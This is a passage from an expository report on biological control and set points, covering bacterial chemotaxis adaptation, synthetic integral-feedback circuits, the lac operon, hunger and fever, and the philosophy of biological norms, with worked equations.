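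This negative feedback explains why the tumbling rate moves back towards its old value, but not why it returns to exactly that value. If CheB also removed methyl groups from inactive receptors, the resting activity would depend on the amount of attractant. Exact adaptation would then need finely tuned enzyme levels, and the tuning would work only for particular concentrations.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found an arrangement that needs no such tuning. In its simplest form, CheR is so outnumbered by receptors that it adds methyl groups at a constant rate, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. Then

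dE/dt = R − BA / (K + A)

where E is the amount of methylated receptor, A is the receptors' activity, R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. Methylation stops changing when

A = KR / (B − R)

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula. If K is 10, R is 1 and B is 3, in arbitrary units, the resting activity is 5. When attractant suddenly halves the activity to 2.5, CheB's rate falls from 1 to 0.6 while CheR's stays at 1. Methyl groups then accumulate until the activity returns to 5.

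Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model, in which each receptor has several methylation sites. When they randomly changed all its parameters by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Their adaptation times varied much more.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this in living bacteria by varying the concentrations of the pathway's proteins. In engineered cells, they set the amount of the enzyme CheR by adding a chemical. They then filmed the cells before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The figures below come from their graphs, as digitised in *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*. Precision compares the resting rates before and after the dose, and a value of 1 means a perfect return.

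| CheR (normal level = 1) | Tumbles per second at rest | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 13 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

Across this range, the resting rate more than tripled and the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute, while the precision stayed fairly close to 1. Cells with no CheR did not tumble. The model had predicted this pattern. Calling the adaptation "exact" is a slight exaggeration, because returns to the resting rate missed by up to 18 per cent in these figures. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and near-perfect adaptation may serve a cell well enough.

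The model also explains why genetically identical bacteria differ. Barkai and Leibler assumed that each cell has about 200 molecules of CheR and 10,000 receptor complexes. With so few CheR molecules, chance differences in their number between cells matter. Both the resting rate and the time to adapt depend on CheR, so they should vary together from cell to cell, as earlier experiments had found.

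### Correction that accumulates

In 2000, Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, analysed this mechanism as integral feedback. In integral feedback, the correction keeps accumulating for as long as there is an error, and it stops changing only when the error is zero. If u is the correction, r the reference and y the measured value, then

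du/dt = k(r − y)

where k sets how fast the correction builds up. Maxwell's "true governor" works this way, and so does methylation in the bacterium. Close to the resting activity A*, the equation for methylation becomes approximately

dE/dt = −c(A − A*)

with c = 0.13 in the example above. The methylation level is therefore a running total of past errors.

The methyl groups store the correction. They cannot store the set point, because a cell that has adapted to more attractant has more methyl groups but the same resting activity. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, make the same distinction in general terms. They describe perfect adaptation as involving a reference signal or set point, established by the concentrations of certain molecules, and a second signal that serves as a "memory trace" of the changed conditions.

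Their main result also shows why integral feedback is weak evidence for a reference. They prove that any chemical reaction network capable of perfect adaptation can be rewritten as a form of integral control, even if it has no feedback loop. The equation for the room with the constant heater could likewise be rewritten to include a target.

### Is the resting rate a reference?

Barkai and Leibler write that the activity is "continuously compared to a reference" value, which they give as KR/(B − R). This expression combines three properties of two enzymes, and no single molecule or state represents it. In that respect the reference is implicit, like the speed that Watt's plain governor holds.

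R alone is a better candidate. CheR adds methyl groups at a rate independent of the activity, CheB removes them at a rate that depends on the activity, and methylation changes by the difference. This resembles the comparison in the spring-loaded governor. R can also vary separately. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 in the example doubles the resting activity from 5 to 10, and Alon and colleagues shifted the tumbling rate of real cells by changing the amount of CheR. Barkai and Leibler note that a cell could do the same over long periods by making more or less of these enzymes.

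So the amount of CheR is arguably a reference signal, although unlike a thermostat's dial, it also changes how fast the loop corrects errors. It can be a reference signal even if it varies randomly from cell to cell, just as a dial still sets the temperature after someone knocks it at random. A more serious doubt is whether the amount of CheR represents a tumbling rate at all. A dial represents a temperature because someone gave it that role. CheR's role may only be to restore the cell's sensitivity, in which case the resting tumbling rate is a by-product. Evidence that cells make more CheR when a higher tumbling rate would serve them better would support calling it a reference signal. Until there is such evidence, the pathway is a borderline case between regulation and control.

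A swimming bacterium may control its receptors' activity, but it does not control the concentration of attractant around it. A rise in attractant lengthens the cell's run, which tends to bring a further rise, so swimming does not return the cell to any particular concentration.

Biologists may still call the resting activity the pathway's goal. Winning allows this for set points in general, as long as the word isn't part of the explanation. The mechanism has a causal tendency to move towards a certain value, and that tendency can be explained without a signal whose content is that the value *should* be reached. The explanation of adaptation above needs no such signal, since it would be the same if the resting rate were bad for the cell.

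### Building a reference into a cell

Engineered cells leave less room for doubt, because their designers know what they put in. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, designed a controller from two kinds of molecule, Z₁ and Z₂, that bind to each other and cancel out. Its purpose is to hold the number of copies of some other molecule, X, at a chosen value. The design has four reactions, which they label reference, measurement, comparison and actuation:

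- The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate m.
- It makes Z₂ at a rate qx, where x is the number of copies of X.
- Z₁ and Z₂ cancel in pairs at a rate nz₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are their numbers.
- Z₁ speeds up the production of X.

The two controller molecules therefore obey

dz₁/dt = m − nz₁z₂

dz₂/dt = qx − nz₁z₂

Each cancellation removes one molecule of each kind, so it does not affect the difference between their numbers. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

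d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = m − qx

The difference z₁ − z₂ accumulates the error. At a steady state it no longer changes, so m = qx and

x = m/q

For example, if m is 30 molecules a minute and q is 0.5 a minute for each copy of X, then x settles at 60. If X starts to break down faster and x falls to 40, the cell makes only 20 molecules of Z₂ a minute but still makes 30 of Z₁. Z₁ then gains on Z₂ by 10 a minute, and production of X speeds up until x is back at 60. The value at which x settles doesn't depend on n or on any property of the reactions that make and destroy X.

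The supply rate m works as an adjustable reference. Doubling it to 60, with no other change to the cell, raises the held value to 120. Halving q would also raise the held value to 120, but q sets the scale of the measurement and isn't a second reference. A thermostat would overheat the room in the same way if its sensor gave half the usual voltage.

The result holds only if the loop is stable, X responds to Z₁, and the controller can reach the chosen value. This controller can only add X, so it cannot bring x below the level the cell would maintain without it. In a noise-free version of the equations, some parameter values make x oscillate forever. But reactions among small numbers of molecules are random, and Briat and colleagues found that in the gene circuit they studied, this randomness steadies the average of x over many cells, which always settles at m/q.

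Growth causes another problem, because a dividing cell dilutes its contents. If dilution removes both controller molecules at a rate g per molecule, the steady state becomes

x = (m − g(z₁ − z₂)) / q

With g at 0.03 a minute and 200 more molecules of Z₁ than of Z₂, x settles at 48 instead of 60. This offset, like the one in Maxwell's moderators, returns because the accumulated error leaks away. A practical version needs either slow dilution or a surplus of Z₁ that is small compared with the rate at which the cell makes Z₁.

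### Tests in living cells and in simulated populations

Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built the first such controller in living cells. They used two proteins from *Bacillus subtilis*, SigW and RsiW. In that bacterium, RsiW keeps SigW inactive until membrane stress leads to RsiW's destruction. In their *E. coli*, SigW served as Z₁ and RsiW as Z₂. SigW switched on the genes for AraC, the protein whose level the controller held steady, and for a fluorescent protein that showed how much AraC there was. AraC switched on the gene for RsiW.

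Two added chemicals adjusted the set point. HSL changed m by raising the production of SigW, and the sugar arabinose changed q by making AraC more active. As the formula predicts, more HSL made the cells brighter and more arabinose made them dimmer.

The researchers then disturbed the loop with an enzyme that breaks down both AraC and the fluorescent protein. The cells' brightness hardly changed, but in cells that had no feedback because they lacked the RsiW gene, it fell by more than 40 per cent in most of the conditions tested. In another version, the circuit controlled an enzyme for making methionine, an amino acid that cells need for growth. When the temperature dropped from 37 to 30 °C, cells with the feedback kept growing at the same rate, while cells without it slowed significantly.

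The circuit adapted fully to the protein-destroying enzyme only within about a three-fold range of output. Outside that range an error remained, but it was smaller than in cells without feedback. Individual cells tended to differ more from one another with the feedback than without it. Within its range, the circuit meets the strict definition of control. SigW production is a physical state that sets the held value, the cell compares it with a measurement by letting the two proteins cancel, and HSL adjusts that production up or down.

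Aoki and colleagues also proved that, in a noisy cell, any controller that gives exact adaptation whatever network it is attached to must contain a cancelling pair of this kind, and that different molecules must carry the set point and the measurement. But the proof assumes that some reaction encodes a set point, so it cannot show that control needs one. It also covers only controllers that work with any network. A circuit that evolved to serve one pathway could be simpler.

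All of the parts above sit in one cell, and making them takes resources that the cell needs for other things. Martinelli, Fiore and colleagues therefore designed a controller spread over several populations of cells (*Multicellular PID control for robust regulation of biological processes*, 2025). One population responds to the present error (proportional control), a second to the accumulated error (integral) and a third to how fast the error is changing (derivative), a combination engineers call PID control. A fourth population, the target cells, contains the gene that the others control. One diffusing chemical carries the measurement from the target cells to the controllers, and another carries the correction back. So far the design has run only in simulations, which ignored the dilution of the cancelling molecules.

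The reference in this design is explicit, but each of the three controller populations needs its own copy. The simplified equations also imply that the loop holds the measurement signal steady rather than the target protein, much like the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor. If all the cells grew and divided twice as fast, the signal would return to its old level, but the target cells would have to contain twice as much of the protein to produce it.

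### Regulation as the work of a separate subsystem

Bich and colleagues agree that you can't tell from a steady record how a cell stays steady, but they look in the mechanism for something other than a reference. They start from a broad definition of control, in which a structure controls a process if it changes how the process runs and the process doesn't change it during that time. In this sense, an enzyme controls the speed of a reaction, and a membrane controls which substances spread where. Together, such first-order controls produce and maintain the cell.

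Such a network can absorb disturbances without any specialised part, which Bich and colleagues call dynamic stability. In their example, the end product of a chain of reactions inhibits the enzyme for the first step, so the chain slows down if the product builds up. Bich and colleagues call this a borderline case but still count it as dynamic stability, because the enzyme, the product and the reaction rates all depend directly on one another. Many biologists, however, regard such negative feedback as the essence of regulation.

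On this account, regulation is second-order control, in which a dedicated subsystem acts on the first-order controls. The subsystem must be dynamically decoupled from the processes it acts on, meaning that it works at its own pace and its effect depends on the structure of its molecules rather than on how much of them the cell is making. The organism must also itself make the subsystem, specific changes inside or outside the organism must trigger it, it must switch the organism from one way of working to another, and the new way of working must cope with the change.

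The main example is the lac operon, a group of genes in *E. coli* for three enzymes that process the sugar lactose. A repressor protein binds to the DNA and blocks these genes, and lactose causes it to detach. The genes switch on only if a second protein, CAP, also helps the cell's machinery start reading them, and CAP is active only when glucose, the more efficient fuel, is scarce.

| Sugar available | Repressor | CAP | Lactose genes |
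|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Blocking | Active | Off |
| Glucose only | Blocking | Inactive | Off |
| Both | Released | Inactive | Off |
| Lactose only | Released | Active | On |

A cell has only about four copies of the repressor. Their number stays roughly constant, but their shape changes when lactose is present. The repressor is therefore decoupled from the metabolism that produces it, and the operon also meets the other four conditions.

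Some of the difference between Bich and colleagues' terms and those used here is only verbal. Their "control" is close to modulation, since an enzyme can speed up a reaction without correcting anything. Their "dynamic stability" covers most of what this report calls regulation, while their "regulation" has no single counterpart here. The repressor and CAP modulate the production of enzymes according to which sugars are present. The genes switch off again when the cell has used up the lactose, so there is some feedback, but it does not hold lactose at any particular level, and the cell does not compare the amount of lactose with a reference. The operon follows a rule in Joslyn's sense, since there are 16 ways to assign "on" or "off" to the four combinations of sugars, and the cell's molecules implement one of them.

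Renaming the categories would not translate one vocabulary into the other, because the two accounts rank the lac operon and the circuit that Aoki and colleagues built in opposite orders. The circuit has an explicit reference, so on the strict definition it controls the level of AraC. But it works through changes in the amounts of SigW and RsiW, and Bich and colleagues say that a regulatory subsystem must not be triggered by changes in the concentration of its own components. They would apparently have to class the circuit as dynamic stability, while the lac operon, which has no reference, is their model of regulation.

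The two rankings reflect different views of what a cell gains. Bich and colleagues argue that a response that must spread through a whole network gets slower as the network grows, whereas a decoupled subsystem can switch the cell quickly. Such a subsystem can also evolve new responses without disrupting the metabolism beneath it. A reference signal lets the cell adjust the value it holds steady, and a mechanism can have either advantage without the other.

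Chemotaxis may have both. Bich and colleagues count it as regulation because the receptors and CheY work independently of metabolism, although metabolism supplies them with energy and parts. The 1999 experiment supports this only in part. As decoupling would suggest, the precision of adaptation hardly depended on how much CheR the cells made, but the resting rate and the speed of adaptation depended on it strongly. Decoupling therefore seems to be a matter of degree, like the difference between a signal and a direct cause.

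Their account does contain a kind of standard, since a regulatory response has to help keep the organism alive. A repressor that never released the DNA would be defective, because it could starve a cell surrounded by lactose. But this standard comes from the response's effect on the cell's survival, and no signal in the operon measures how far the cell is from meeting it.

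## Hunger and fever: norm signals in animals

Unlike the lac operon, many animals have signals that indicate how well they are meeting their needs. When a cheetah's blood sugar falls, the cheetah gets hungry, hunts, and eats until it is full. Hooker and his fellow philosopher Wayne Christensen based their account of biological norms on signals like hunger.

An organism has to keep rebuilding itself. Unlike a crystal, a cell falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and materials and turning them into new parts. The metabolic cycle repairs and replaces the body's parts, and the behavioural cycle has to supply food in a form and at a time that metabolism can use. Hooker calls the capacity to keep both cycles going "autonomy", and treats it as the basic standard by which an organism's activities succeed or fail.

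For a single cell, Hooker thinks, the only measure of success is whether it goes on living. A large animal that relied on this measure would find out that it had eaten too little only when it died, so animals have evolved substitute measures that give earlier warning. In Hooker's account, hunger measures how far blood sugar has dropped below the level metabolism needs, and satiation registers its return to that level. Thirst does the same for water. Aches, fears and pleasures reflect the animal's condition more broadly.

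To illustrate the cycle with invented numbers, suppose an animal burns 5 units of stored sugar an hour, gets hungry when the store falls to 40 units and feels full at 100. After a meal it can rest for 12 hours before hunger starts a hunt. If the hunt takes 2 hours, the store falls to 30, and the animal eats 70 units before satiation ends the meal. If the next hunt takes 6 hours, the store falls to 10 and the animal eats 90 units. An animal that always ate 70 units would get back only to 80 after the longer hunt.

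In control terms, hunger is an error signal, not a reference signal. It indicates that the store is too low, but the level of 40 units need not exist as a separate state. A nerve cell that fires whenever sugar falls below a threshold would be enough to produce hunger, and that threshold would be part of the cell's chemistry. Joslyn's sea creature was a borderline case because the right temperature was similarly built into its sensor. So a norm signal is good evidence that an animal compares its condition with something, but weaker evidence that it has an explicit reference.

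### A norm learned from failed hunts

A mosquito searching for blood follows local chemical gradients in a stereotyped way. It does not evaluate the result, so a failed search does not change the next one. A bumblebee learns which flowers currently give the most nectar, but it cannot change the standard by which it judges them. Hooker thinks a young cheetah can change its standards. When it breaks cover too soon, the prey escapes and the cheetah stays hungry. After enough failures, it learns to get closer before it charges.

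The cheetah now has a norm for how close to get to its prey, although no particular distance matters to its metabolism. Distance matters only because hunger signaled that earlier hunts had failed. The learned norm is useful because it provides an error signal while the cheetah can still correct the distance, whereas hunger signals failure only after the hunt is over.

Hooker says that the more explicit norm signals are to an animal, the more it can elaborate and modify its norms through learning. Hunger can start a cheetah's chase, but other processes in the cheetah can also use the signal. A hungry cheetah can therefore learn from what preceded a failure, hold back to creep closer, or stop hunting for a while to protect its cubs. A thermostat also has an explicit reference, but it cannot use its past errors to construct a second one.

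The cheetah is only an illustration, though, and Hooker has not shown that cubs learn from hunger. A cub might learn just as well from seeing its prey escape, before it feels any hungrier. To find out, researchers would have to separate the two, for example by feeding some cubs after failed hunts.

### Fever and the defended temperature

Fever is a better test case for an explicit reference, because the value the body defends seems to move. A runner on a hot day and a patient whose fever is still rising can both be at 38 °C. The runner flushes, sweats and looks for shade, but the patient shivers, turns pale and asks for another blanket. If fever were simply a failure to get rid of heat, the patient should behave like the runner.

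The textbook explanation is that infection has raised the set point. In the version *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* gives medical students, messengers from the immune system reach the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. There they trigger production of prostaglandin E2, which acts on temperature-sensitive neurons and moves the target from, say, 37 to 39 °C. The patient then feels cold at 37 °C and shivers until the body reaches 39 °C. On this view, temperature regulation is working normally but towards a different target.

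Fish provide independent evidence because they cannot warm themselves by shivering. According to *Using zebrafish to understand reciprocal interactions between the nervous and immune systems*, infected fish typically choose warmer water than healthy fish do. In one experiment, zebrafish that could choose their temperature survived a virus with no signs of disease, unlike fish kept at their usual 28 °C. The changed preference also has a plausible mechanism. *Vertebrate behavioral thermoregulation* describes neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that respond to prostaglandin E2 and inhibit other neurons that can make an animal seek the cold.

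Fever is therefore stronger evidence of a reference than a steady 37 °C is. A steady temperature could result from a balance of heat gained and lost, as in the room with the constant heater, but such a balance does not explain why someone at 38 °C would want a blanket.

### One thermostat or many

In the 1960s, physiologists pictured a single master controller in the hypothalamus that compared the temperature there with a reference and adjusted the sweat glands, muscles and blood vessels accordingly. Some neurons in the hypothalamus change their firing rate with temperature and others do not, so the second group seemed a natural source for the reference signal. According to *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology* (Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues, 2025), most thermal physiologists now reject this idea. One piece of evidence against it is that the temperature of the hypothalamus in freely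 moving pigs often swung by 1 °C without any apparent response.

In the best-known criticism, Romanovsky (2007) argued in *Thermoregulation* that body temperature results from several largely independent loops, each with its own sensors, nerve pathways and effector (an actuator such as a muscle or a sweat gland). Behaviour depends more on skin temperature, while automatic responses such as shivering depend more on core temperature. Rats with damage to the preoptic area can still seek warmth or cold, although their automatic responses need that area. Nobody has found a coordinator that unites the loops. They could coordinate without one, because each loop changes the body temperature to which all the others respond.

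Romanovsky's strongest evidence is that the thresholds of different loops can move separately. In rats in shock from bacterial toxins, the threshold for producing extra heat in the cold fell by about 2 °C, while the threshold for losing heat through the tail fell by a few tenths of a degree at most. If one reference governed both loops, the thresholds should have moved together.

A simple model shows what this does to the idea of a target. Suppose a person's shivering produces 200 watts for each degree below one threshold, and sweating removes 200 watts for each degree above another. Without either response, the person would gain 20 watts in a warm room and lose 60 watts in a cold one. (The model ignores the fact that a warmer body loses more heat anyway.)

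| Condition | Shivers below | Sweats above | Settles in warm room | Settles in cold room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 36.5 °C | 37 °C | 37.1 °C | 36.2 °C |
| Both thresholds up | 38.5 °C | 39 °C | 39.1 °C | 38.2 °C |
| Only shivering up | 38.5 °C | 37 °C | 37.8 °C | 37.6 °C |
| Only shivering down | 34.5 °C | 37 °C | 37.1 °C | 34.2 °C |

When both thresholds rise by 2 degrees, the result looks the same as raising a single set point by 2 degrees. When only the shivering threshold rises, the person shivers and sweats at once, and in the warm room the fever reaches only 37.8 °C. When only the shivering threshold falls, as roughly happened in the rats, body temperature drifts unopposed between 34.5 and 37 °C. In this case, shown in the last row, the body defends no single temperature.

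Romanovsky therefore wanted to replace "set point" with "balance point", the temperature at which all the gains and losses cancel. His later review, *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018), presents the federation of independent loops as the consensus. The physiologist Michel Cabanac had already objected, in *Adjustable set point* (2006), that it was premature to abandon the concepts of set point and fever. But his definition allows the system's structure to determine a set point without a separate signal. Such a set point is an implicit reference, like the speed that Watt's plain governor holds. Independent loops could easily have one, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

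Mitchell and colleagues take an intermediate position, accepting independent loops but keeping "set point" for the threshold at which each effector switches on. They point out that a mammal never settles at such a threshold, because it always makes heat and so always needs some active heat-losing response. Their model is a water tank with inlet and outlet valves, each worked by its own float. The tank keeps its level fairly steady without a reference signal, and they conclude that the body does not need one either.

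Even so, the body's loops may have a reference signal, and fever gives some reason to think they have something close to one. In fever, prostaglandin E2 shifts the body's thresholds much as a screw on each float would change the level at which its valve opens. It is a physical state that can vary independently of the room and the body's heat loss, and the loops respond to it. It also seems to act on more than one loop. Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, reports evidence that it acts in the hypothalamus to generate fever and also on a brainstem relay that carries temperature signals to the hypothalamus. Its action on the relay seems to hold back the heat defences that would otherwise fight the fever, which is the problem in the third row of the table.

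The amount of prostaglandin E2 represents at most a shift in the thresholds, not a temperature of 39 °C. Without it, the neurons' own properties set the thresholds. An animal with a fever is therefore best described as having several controllers with partly explicit references, and it need not have a single controller for its body temperature.

### Set points that follow the load

In fever, something outside the temperature loops moves their thresholds. In other cases, the held value moves because the loop is working harder. Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control*, model such cases with a regulated substance A and a controller substance E. In one version E increases the supply of A, and A speeds up the breakdown of E:

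dE/dt = s − V × E/(M + E) × A/(K + A)

Here s is the rate at which the body makes E, and V is the fastest rate at which it can break E down. M and K are the amounts of E and A at which the two fractions equal one half. If M is zero, the amount of E drops out of the equation, and A always returns to Ks/(V − s). This is integral feedback, and the formula has the same form as the one for the resting activity of a bacterium's receptors.

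If M is not zero, the level at which A settles depends on E. With K at 8, s at 0.028, V at 0.5 and M at 7.52, A settles at about 3 when E is 2, but at about 1 when E is 8. A heavier drain on A raises E, and A then settles at a lower level. Risvoll and colleagues treat this as a change in the set point, whereas earlier papers, including some by the same group, treated it as a deviation from a fixed set point.

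They think such variation could be an advantage because it makes the controller's work easier. Their example is a water tank, but the effect can also be calculated for the reservoir with the hand valve. With the valve at 5 and the water 4 metres deep, the reservoir released 10 litres a second. If the inflow rises to 12 litres a second, the valve must be opened to 6 to keep the water at that depth. If the water is allowed to rise to 4.84 metres, the pressure is higher and the valve only needs to be opened to about 5.5.

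Risvoll and colleagues model a rise in daily sodium intake from 500 to 2,300 milligrams. In their model, aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium, falls from 0.83 to 0.19 nanomoles per litre, so the body excretes more sodium. Blood sodium still rises by about 7 per cent, from 0.135 to 0.145 moles per litre. In the 1980s, physiologists argued over whether sodium has a fixed set point that it exceeds whenever we eat salt, or no fixed set point.

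The model cannot settle that argument, because Risvoll and colleagues choose its constants to reproduce the measured levels and define the variable set point so that the steady level of A always equals it. Since the steady level can never differ from this set point, the set point is not much of a target, as with the rewritten equation for the room with the constant heater. A variable set point of this kind usefully describes how a loop responds to its load, but it is no reason to look for a reference signal.

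### Acting before anything has gone wrong

A thermostat responds only after the room has begun to cool. Animals often act sooner, and the neuroscientist Peter Sterling and others use the term "allostasis" for regulation that adjusts the body for a need before it arises. This seems to conflict with the strict definition, on which a controller responds to a departure from its reference, because no departure has occurred yet.

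Romanovsky describes skin temperature as a signal that lets the body respond before its core cools. Suppose shivering starts when a weighted average, nine-tenths core temperature and one-tenth skin temperature, falls below 36.5 °C. With the core at 37 °C and the skin at 33 °C, the average is 36.6 °C. When the person steps into the cold and the skin cools to 28 °C, the average drops to 36.1 °C and shivering starts, although the core is still at 37 °C. Because the loop responds to the average, it needs no prediction, only a sensor in a place that cools first. Small animals rely more on their skin in this way, presumably because their cores cool faster.

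Fever may also involve anticipation. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* describes it as a prediction that a warmer body will fight infection better. On this account, anticipation changes the reference and ordinary error correction brings body temperature to it, so the definition already covers this case. "Prediction" may be too strong a word, since fever could equally be a fixed response that evolved because heat usually helped.

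A heating system with a weather forecast is a harder case. The room is at 20 °C, as it should be, but the system calculates that it will be at 18 °C in an hour unless the heating increases. It acts on

u = K(r − ŷ)

where ŷ is the predicted temperature. The present error is zero and the predicted error is 2 degrees. This system has a reference and compares something with it, and it would be strange to deny that it controls the temperature only because it does so more promptly than a thermostat.

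So the definition should cover predicted departures, provided the controller compares the prediction with a reference. The heater with an outdoor thermometer also acts before the room cools, but it never compares a predicted room temperature with 20 °C, so it only modulates. The forecasting system should also start each prediction from the room's measured temperature. Otherwise it would keep heating a room that guests had already warmed.

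Hooker accepts responses of this kind. He remarks that acting on a stand-in for error, before the actual error occurs, has obvious advantages and may have favoured the evolution of learning in mammals. The cheetah's norm of nearness is such a stand-in, because when the gap is too wide, the hunt has not yet failed but probably will.

### Establishing a norm and following one

Hooker claims both that an organism's need to survive makes some conditions good or bad for it, and that the organism acts on signals of those conditions. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, separate the two claims, using a distinction from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem. They noticed that existing simulations usually covered only one of them. Either the modeller decided in advance what would kill the simulated animal and studied how it behaved, or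 the model included a metabolism but no behaviour.

Their own simulated cell has both. Its metabolism consists of a substance A, which turns food F into more of itself and also decays. With the constants they chose,

dA/dt = FA²/2 − 0.075A³ − A

The first term is the growth of A, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. With food at 1.4, A can stay steady at three levels: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 grows to 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 dies. If food stays below about 1.1, a cell dies however much A it starts with. These limits follow from the reaction rates rather than from a rule about death written into the program, which is what Barandiaran and Egbert mean by establishing a norm.

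A cell is viable if it would survive with food at its present level, and precarious if it would die unless food increased. For example, with A at 5 and food at 1.0, A falls by about 1.9 per unit of time, and only more food can save the cell. For each precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert define the smallest steady increase in food that would rescue the cell in time. They call the set of these increases the normative field. A cell with little A left needs a large increase because it has little time.

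They then let the cell swim towards food in runs and tumbles, like *E. coli*, although random errors sometimes misled it. A cell follows the norm, in their sense, when its movement changes the food supply in the direction the field requires. Three cells started at different distances from the richest spot. Two survived, one of them after making two wrong turns. The third died even though it was swimming towards the food, because it was too far away to reach it in time.

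The last result is useful because it separates following the norm from surviving. A cell can deviate from the norm and recover, or follow it and still die. In older models, the only distinction was whether an organism had crossed the boundary of death.

But Barandiaran and Egbert are clear that nothing in the cell represents the norm. The field describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and they deny that norms have any causal effect. The cell's swimming depends on whether food is increasing, not on A, so it would climb the gradient the same way if it were already thriving. They call this following a norm blindly. On the strict definition, the cell does not control its supply of A, because it neither measures A nor compares it with anything.

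They suggest making the swimming depend on A as well, and mention that many real bacteria adjust their movement to their metabolic state. Such a cell would have something like hunger. It would still need a reference to count as a controller, but at least its behaviour would respond to the condition its survival depends on. They also concede that a single reaction is far from being a living individual.

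### Does survival supply the "should"?

Hooker holds that hunger gets its normative character from survival. One can object that survival explains why hunger exists without making it a signal of what *should* be the case. Animals that never got hungry starved, which explains why today's animals get hungry. Scars also exist because healing helped our ancestors survive, but a scar is not a signal of how anything should be.

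Barandiaran and Egbert recall David Hume's point that statements about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. A cell with A at 5 and food at 1.0 will die unless it gets more food. To conclude that the cell ought to get more food, we must also assume that it ought to live. A candle flame also goes out without oxygen, but few people think this gives the flame a norm.

Defenders of the survival account reply that organisms differ from flames. Following Kant, Barandiaran and Egbert look for norms in the conditions that make an organism possible. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom an organism's existence depends on "whether what is to be done is done". Hooker similarly says that self-regeneration gives an organism a perspective from which things go well or badly. This explains why we talk about success and failure in cheetahs but not in flames. But it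 still gives us only conditional statements, such as that a cheetah must eat if it is to go on existing.

The standard also fits some of Hooker's own examples badly. A cheetah that stops hunting to protect her cubs puts her own regeneration at risk, yet she does not seem to be malfunctioning. Evolution explains her behaviour, since cheetahs that protected their cubs left more descendants. The philosopher Ruth Millikan derives biological norms from this kind of history. Hooker cannot easily adopt her account, because he requires norms to rest on conditions available to the organism now, and an animal has no access to its evolutionary past.

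A reference signal needs less than either account tries to provide. The thermostat's dial setting was normative in a thin sense, because a mismatch made the device change the room and not the dial. Hunger has the same direction of fit. A hungry animal removes the mismatch by eating, and would do so even if its appetite were ruining its health. A signal therefore does not have to aid survival to be normative in this thin sense. A link to survival is not sufficient either, because the simulated cell's survival depends on A, yet no signal in the cell specifies how much A there should be.

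Survival provides a standard for judging reference signals. *What is Balance?* (Wilkinson, 2025) describes a set point as a proxy for a state of the world, which works only if it is calibrated correctly. A taste for sugar that served our ancestors well can make us ill where sugar is cheap. A fever of 39 °C may help a patient fight an infection, while one of 41 °C may do more harm than good, even if the body holds it there perfectly.

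## A particle on a spring: steady states described as expectations

We can use survival to judge an organism's reference signals. Some theorists go further and describe anything that persists as if it expected, or even preferred, to be in its usual states. A bead on a spring illustrates their reasoning.

The bead sits in a liquid so thick that its speed is proportional to the force on it. The spring pulls it towards a point m, and the molecules of the liquid keep knocking it about. Its position x changes according to

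dx/dt = −k(x − m) + noise

where k is the strength of the pull. The noise has size s, which means that without the spring the knocks would typically carry the bead a distance s√t in t seconds.

The bead never stops moving, but it soon reaches a steady state, in which the share of time it spends at each position no longer changes. These shares form a bell curve centred on m, with variance s²/(2k). If m is 10 micrometres, k is 2 and s is 2 (with time in seconds), the variance is 1, and the bead spends about 95 per cent of its time between 8 and 12 micrometres.

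The "surprise" of a position is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rare positions have high surprise. For this bell curve,

surprise = k(x − m)²/s² + constant

At 13 micrometres the surprise is 4.5 above its minimum, because the bead is about 90 times less likely to be there than at 10 micrometres. The slope of the surprise is 2k(x − m)/s². Multiplying that slope by −s²/2 gives −k(x − m), which is the average velocity the spring produces. At 13 micrometres, both calculations give 6 micrometres per second back towards m.

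On average, the bead moves as if it were reducing its surprise by correcting departures from an expected position. But it has no comparator and no signal that represents its position. We calculated the surprise from how much time the bead spends at each position.

The "expected" position also shifts when something pushes the bead. If the liquid starts to flow at 4 micrometres per second, the bead settles around 12 micrometres, which becomes its least surprising position. Similarly, the target in the rewritten equation for the room with the constant heater changed with the weather.

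### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made this link between steady states and surprise part of a general theory, the free energy principle. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say that many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist. Friston and his colleagues instead ask, "if things exist, what must they do?"

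In this account, a thing has a steady state and a boundary between its inside and its outside. The boundary is statistical, meaning that once we know its state, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. A cell's membrane is the usual example. Part of the boundary counts as sensory and part as active.

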